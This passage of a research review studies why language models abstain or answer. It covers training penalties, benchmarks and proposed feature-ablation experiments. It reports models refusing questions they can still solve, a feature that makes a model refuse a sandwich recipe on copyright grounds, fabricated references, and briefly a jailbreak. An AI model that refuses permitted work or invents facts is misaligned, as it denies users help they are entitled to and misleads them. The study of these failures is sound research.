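Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters eventually recovered, as their theory predicts, but they ran that experiment only once. The theory applies only if answering everything loses points on average, all questions share a bounded signal such as φ, and the model can choose to abstain during training. Their proofs also don't extend to an ordinary transformer, in which answers and refusals share parameters, so the experiments are the main evidence that real language models can fail this way.

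Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can also alter the penalty. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and GRPO rescales their rewards by how much they vary within the group. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, the rescaled reward for that answer is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the original penalty was 1 or 100. So once answers become rare, GRPO trains the model as though λ were 1, with a threshold of 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this rescaling, so their penalties should have kept their intended size.

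In one run by Mohamadi and colleagues, with λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% at around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. They interpret this as temporary overcaution that gave way to selective answering. In terms of the crude model, training may have first raised b and then produced a signal of solvability that inhibits abstention. The result would be something like the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues propose for Claude. But Mohamadi and colleagues recorded only the model's behaviour, and a model that answers by default and abstains when it detects a hard puzzle could have ended up with the same abstention rates.

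Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to abstain from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, which earns

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. A separate reward encourages correct answers. Developers then choose a threshold at deployment and withhold any answer with a lower reported confidence. In their experiments on language models, this increased accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. A system built this way would also have its default in plain sight, because the threshold is a number that the developer sets outside the network.

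### The effect of training for reasoning

Most developers now train models to reason at length before answering, often with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics and code. *AbstentionBench* tested how this affects abstention. It has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, and others contain a false premise, leave out necessary information or depend on personal opinion.

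The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions where a model should abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the chat models. They also abstained less on mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had removed essential information, even though reasoning training covers these subjects best. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

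The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. This is another case in which information about ignorance exists but has little effect on the reply. This result doesn't show that a right-or-wrong reward directly caused the problem, because both models learned by imitating written reasoning from other models.

Tülu 3, an open series of models with a published checkpoint after each training stage, provides a better test of the reward. The developers started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse replies), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The first two stages mostly made the models better at abstaining, and RLVR made them worse. Results at 70 billion parameters were consistent with this. RLVR used mathematics and instruction-following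 tasks with checkable answers, and the researchers suspect that optimising for these influenced how the model handled questions with no answer.

Supervised fine-tuning generally raised abstention, but it sharply reduced abstention on questions that lacked necessary context, perhaps because the training data contained few such prompts. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if fine-tuning only moved one default that applied to every question. They are easier to explain if each kind of question has its own value of b or its own triggers.

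The Tülu results and Naboulsi's finding that later training greatly increases fabrication can both be true, because the two studies count different things. A chat model can express doubt about a question and still invent a reference. *AbstentionBench* may count the doubt as abstention, while Naboulsi counts the invented reference as fabrication. Naboulsi's checkpoints almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it.

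### From a training recipe to a default

The penalty for errors suggests where an ideal model's default should lie. Answering pays when c is above λ/(1 + λ), which is the same as saying that ln(c/(1 − c)) is above ln λ. We can therefore write the abstention score as

score = ln λ − ln(c/(1 − c))

Let c₀ now stand for the model's confidence before it has any sign of whether it knows the answer (this is unrelated to the c₀ of Che and colleagues). The default is then

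b = ln λ − ln(c₀/(1 − c₀))

Recognition raises confidence above c₀, which lowers the score, and unfamiliarity does the reverse. If c₀ is 30%, b is +0.85 for a penalty of 1 and +1.95 for a penalty of 3. For any penalty below about 0.43, b is negative, and with no penalty the model should always answer. On this account, developers who punish errors more heavily or train on harder questions should tend to produce models that abstain by default.

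Real training constrains b much less than this suggests. Nearly every training question contains some sign of whether the model knows the answer, so the reward depends mostly on b + u, the score for unrecognised entities, and b − k, the score for recognised ones. Model A abstains by default and Model B answers by default, but both have the same two scores, so they would earn the same reward. Which one emerges may depend on what the network learns first. If training first makes the model more cautious about everything, as Che and colleagues describe, the result would tend towards Model A. If the model first learns to refuse questions about unfamiliar names, using features already in the base model, the result would tend towards Model B.

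The same ambiguity affects comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose RLVR makes a model answer questions about unfamiliar names that it used to decline. In Model A, b could have fallen from 2 to −1, which reverses the default. In Model B, u could have fallen from 3 to 0, which removes the trigger but leaves the default unchanged. Both models would now score −1 on an unfamiliar name and still answer questions about familiar ones. The decline in abstention that *AbstentionBench* measured in Tülu 3 is compatible with either change.

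## Experiments that would tell a general mechanism from a quirk of one model

To find out whether training changed a model's default or only the signals that override it, an experimenter has to remove those signals. Ferrando and colleagues came close when they removed the "unknown" direction from Gemma 2 2B. But as of October 2026, no one appears to have removed the recognition and unfamiliarity signals together, at natural strengths, in several chat models.

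### What each hypothesis predicts

The three hypotheses make different predictions about most of these experiments.

| Experiment | Abstention by default | Answering by default | No fixed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "known" features on familiar questions | Abstains | Answers, unless the removal reactivates "unknown" features | Depends on the kind of question |
| Remove "unknown" features on unfamiliar questions | Still abstains | Answers | Depends on the kind of question |
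| Remove both on any question | Abstains | Answers | Close to the boundary, or depends on the kind of question |
| Give a chat prompt with no question in it | Abstention features are strongly active | Abstention features are inactive or weak | Abstention features compete with others that promote a reply |
| Put a base model in chat format | Guesses, because the default comes from assistant training | Guesses, and assistant training keeps this default | Guesses, and assistant training adds a competing pathway |

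Removing both sets of features may seem redundant. In the crude model of abstention, removing recognition from a familiar question already leaves only the default, b. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities inhibited the "unknown name" features as well as the "can't answer" group, so removing recognition could switch the unfamiliarity signal, u, back on. Suppose that a model has b = −1 and u = 3, and that recognition does nothing except switch u off. Its scores on a familiar question would be:

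| | Recognition intact | Recognition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity free to respond | −1, answers | +2, abstains |
| Unfamiliarity held at zero | −1, answers | −1, answers |

This model answers by default, but an experimenter who removed only recognition would conclude that it abstains by default. The refusal that Lindsey and colleagues produced on the Karpathy prompt could have arisen this way, because inhibiting recognition also made the "unknown name" features more active.

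Redundancy can also hide a component's role. If either of two components can trigger a response alone, as in an OR gate, removing one changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines interventions that corrupt a component in a normal run with interventions that restore it in a corrupted run, and reports that together they can distinguish OR gates from AND gates and from components whose effects add up. Applying this to abstention would also mean removing both signals and restoring them one at a time.

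The experimenter could give the model a prompt with no question, such as a shopping list or a remark about the weather, and measure how active its abstention features are. The reply would not be informative, because there is nothing to answer or to abstain from. To judge whether the features are active enough to cause abstention, the experimenter could compare their activity with the level at which the same model abstains on half of a set of ordinary questions.

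All three hypotheses predict that a base model will guess, so the experiment in the last row cannot decide between them, but it can show where a default comes from. Lindsey and colleagues got Claude to guess by removing the chat format while keeping the trained weights. The experiment in the last row instead puts a base model in the chat format. If the base model abstained by default, it would probably have learned to do so from chatbot transcripts in its pretraining text, and the developer's training recipe would matter less than it seems to.

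### A test across models

Every model should get the same questions about people, cities, films and commercial products. Some entities would be famous and some invented. A third group of questions would ask about a famous entity but request a fact the model can't supply, such as a minor paper by a well-known researcher. Besides testing default refusal, this group tests whether models hallucinate because recognizing an entity suppresses abstention. If so, removing the "known" features should turn many of the false answers in this group into abstentions.

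Models know different things, so the researchers would need to check what each one can recall, as Ferrando and colleagues did, and also analyse the questions on which all the models' labels agree. Each question should have several wordings, none of which invites the model to abstain. With 200 questions for each combination of group and topic, the 95% margin of error on an abstention rate is at most about 7 percentage points. With 30, the number Kazei used for each steering condition, the margin can reach 18 points.

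The interventions should stay within the range of activity that the model produces by itself. One way to do this is to set the activation along a direction to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount:

x_new = x + (t − d·x) d

Here x is the residual-stream vector, d is a direction of length 1, and t is the target value. To remove a signal, the experimenter would set t to the average of d·x on prompts that name no entity. To swap signals, the experimenter would use the average on the opposite kind of question. The experimenter also has to hold the "unknown" direction at its target in later layers, or the network may restore the signal after the first intervention.

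Directions that separate two kinds of prompt equally well can differ in how strongly they steer a model. When Kazei refitted his refusal probe to Qwen's activations from just before the final rescaling, it was as accurate as before, but steering with it had only half the effect. A weak result in one model might therefore come from the choice of direction. Researchers could guard against this by finding each direction by at least two methods.

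Experiments should also let attention patterns respond to the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful information, in which Claude began to comply and then switched to refusing at the start of a new sentence. When they switched off features for new sentences but froze the attention patterns, Claude refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. Studies of different models could easily differ in this choice, and so could find opposite effects from the same intervention.

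Random directions of the same size are the minimum control, but experiments that remove whole components need a stricter one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses random sets with as many attention heads and as many MLPs as the circuit. This matters because MLPs are only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but up to 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani found there. Nguyen and colleagues describe their random sets as matched for size, and on average a quarter of their circuits' components are MLPs. If they matched only size, their random sets would have contained far fewer MLPs than the circuits and would probably have done less damage, whatever the circuits' role.

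Another useful control is to remove the circuit for an unrelated task. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that this reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Before a circuit is called specific to abstention, removing it should be shown to affect abstention more than removing a circuit for another task, such as addition.

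The choice of models should separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the base model. Researchers could take three base models from different developers and give each one three kinds of assistant training: one with no penalty for errors, one with a moderate penalty, and one with examples of refusing unfamiliar questions. They would repeat the interventions on the base models and on checkpoints throughout training. If post-training determines the default, as Kazei suggests, the sign of b should follow the recipe across all three base models. If the sign follows the base model instead, pretraining matters more than his account implies.

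Outside researchers could run all of these experiments on open models, but only Anthropic could run them on Claude, whose weights are not public. The graders should judge full replies without knowing which intervention produced them. Kazei similarly had Claude regrade replies from his steering experiments blind, and its grades agreed with Qwen's original grades.

### Results that would count against each hypothesis

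The hypothesis that a model abstains by default would fail if removing both signals at natural strengths made the model answer most factual questions, while it kept abstaining under the random controls. The hypothesis could still hold for some topics, so the researchers should report results for questions about people separately. A clear negative result in one model would also refute the claim that every chat model abstains by default, though the mechanism could still be common.

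If a model instead keeps abstaining after researchers remove both the recognition and unfamiliarity signals, that would count against the idea that it answers by default. But the test works only if both signals are completely removed. Some of the unfamiliarity signal may lie along directions the researchers missed, and this could be enough to keep the model abstaining. Leftover recognition could likewise keep a model answering. After each removal, researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations and trust the result only if the probe can no longer distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones.

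The hypothesis of no fixed default is harder to refute because almost any mixed result seems to support it, so researchers need to commit in advance to what would count against it. For example, they could agree that it fails if, with both signals removed, a model abstains on more than 80% of questions in every topic and wording, or on fewer than 20% in every one. If the rates fall between these limits, researchers would still need to show that the model has competing pathways. Removing the components that promote an answer should make it abstain more, and removing those that promote abstention should make it answer more. Nguyen and colleagues did not see this pattern consistently.

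### What "the same circuit" could mean

Several models could give the same result without having the same circuit. "The same circuit" can mean the same behaviour, the same causal roles or matching features. Behaviour is too weak a standard, because models with opposite defaults can give identical replies.

Causal roles are the most useful standard for comparing defaults across models. Two models would share Claude's proposed mechanism if, in both, the chat format activates something that promotes abstention, its effect is strong enough to cause abstention when no other signal is present, and recognition inhibits it. They would still share the mechanism if one used a single feature in layer 10 and the other used forty features spread over the second half of the network.

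Components with similar roles can appear at different depths in different models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compared circuits for a range of language tasks in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The tasks fell into nearly the same families in both, such as factual recall and subject–verb agreement. But the components common to many tasks were in early layers in GPT-2 Small and in layers 9 and 10 in Pythia. Removing the Pythia components had little clear effect on any task. Because depth can differ in this way, *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, argues that researchers should ask separately whether two models represent the same concepts and whether they do so at the same depth.

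Estimates of how closely circuits match across models vary widely. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports 52% to 82% structural similarity between circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Modular arithmetic is a favourable case because it has an exact mathematical definition. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models with about a billion parameters used different mechanisms for composed tasks. It concludes that if the same is true of much larger models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude.

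Matching features is the most demanding standard, and the methods for it have improved recently. Researchers used to train a separate dictionary for each model and then pair features with similar activity, but they could match only a minority of features this way. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is the same feature in all four.

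| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained, compared with a separate dictionary for each model | 96.6% |
| Median correlation of a feature's activity between models | 0.785 |
| Features that all four models select for the same token, out of 128 | 59 on average |
| Correlation between models in how strongly features affect the output | 0.48 |

The correlation in activity is 1.8 times as high as the correlation from matching separate dictionaries. Some of this agreement is by design, because training rewards features that can reconstruct several models at once. For the minority of features with clear labels, labels written for one model also described the same feature fairly well in the others, even though Ognev and colleagues did not train for agreement in meaning.

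The last row of the table matters most for abstention. Features that represent the same concept in two models often have different effects, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that their functions partially align. A feature for unfamiliar names could therefore exist in both Qwen and Gemma but trigger abstention only in Gemma. Brzezinka's results suggest this, since a probe could detect invented entities in models that never abstained.

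A refusal mechanism can also be specific to one model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two models at a time using a dictionary with one section for features the models share and a separate section for features specific to each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature for refusing on copyright grounds that had no counterpart in a DeepSeek model. Suppressing the feature stopped these refusals, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. The DeepSeek model did not refuse on these grounds, so the difference in features corresponded to a difference in behaviour.

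Their method could also directly test whether abstention features match across models. To translate a steering direction from Llama to Qwen, they found the shared features closest to it in Llama and took a weighted average of the same features' directions in Qwen. A direction for flattering the user had much the same effect in both models. Researchers could translate Gemma's "unknown" direction into Llama the same way and see whether it makes Llama abstain at a strength that Llama's own "unknown" direction normally reaches.

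### What can imitate a shared mechanism or hide one

The studies of abstention used different methods on different models, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with two standard methods and measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.23 for two methods applied to the same task, but 0.56 for one method applied to two different tasks. The method affected the circuit more than the task did. Some of the apparent difference between Claude and Qwen could come from using circuit tracing on one and probes on the other.

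Dictionaries can create false differences between models by splitting a concept into several features. Ognev and colleagues found two features for the word "United" in their dictionary. If one model's dictionary has a single feature for unfamiliar names and another's has five, removing the top feature will have a large effect in the first model and a small one in the second, even if the two models work the same way.

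Features can also change when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable features tend to be rare and to have little effect individually, but lie within a region of the activation space that is reproducible across retrainings. This is a good reason to remove a small group of directions together instead of a single feature.

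A dictionary trained on a base model may lack the relevant feature. Ognev and colleagues attached the chat model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to their base-model dictionary and reconstructed its activations as well as a dedicated dictionary did. But they trained on educational web pages, which contain few apologies from an assistant, so this result may not hold for refusals. The base-model dictionary that Kazei used fitted Qwen's chat activations much less closely.

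Transcoders have a similar gap, because the error nodes in an attribution graph have no interpretation and could contain part of a default push towards abstention. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models, so a connection that appears with both kinds is more credible.

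Researchers who group features by hand may find the group they expect. A fixed rule would be better, and Lindsey and colleagues used one to study safety refusals. They made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by average influence, which identified several dozen that mattered consistently. Applying the same procedure to 200 unfamiliar names in each model would make the groups comparable across models.

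Other artefacts make models look more alike than they are. A standard crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models, is biased towards shared features because each one helps to reconstruct both models' activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that this exaggerates the overlap when the activations differ a lot, and that some supposedly shared features pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken modified the crosscoder to correct this bias, but their version flagged more false differences than the standard one in a test with known answers. When they applied it to real models, most of the features it marked as exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

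Prompts and scoring can make models look more alike or more different than they are. An instruction that invites abstention could make every model seem to abstain by default. Scoring only the first token can make two models with the same policy look different, unless each has its own list of refusal openings. Researchers would also need to recheck after each intervention that first-token scores still match the full replies.

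### Why ten models are not ten independent cases

Nguyen and colleagues found answer-promoting and abstention-promoting components in all ten of their models. But these are two sizes from each of five families, and models in the same family usually share much of their data, architecture and assistant training. Different families overlap too. They are all transformers, their developers draw on much of the same public text, and some developers train on the outputs of other companies' models, which may pass on patterns of abstention as well as wording.

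Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, then n models provide as much information about the average as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten models are worth 2.7, and no number of additional models can raise this above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for abstention mechanisms, and real models are not equally related. The formula still shows why a few models with separate origins can be more informative than dozens of close relatives.

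Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, then found a similar one in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and described this as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it may have inherited the feature.

Two chat models built on the same base model differ mainly in their later training, so a difference in their defaults is good evidence of what that training does. But evidence that a mechanism is general has to come from models that share as little as possible. OLMo is a good candidate because its developer publishes the training data, so researchers could check it for transcripts of other assistants. If OLMo, Claude and Qwen all abstained with both signals removed, that would be better evidence for a general default than the same result in ten models from two families.
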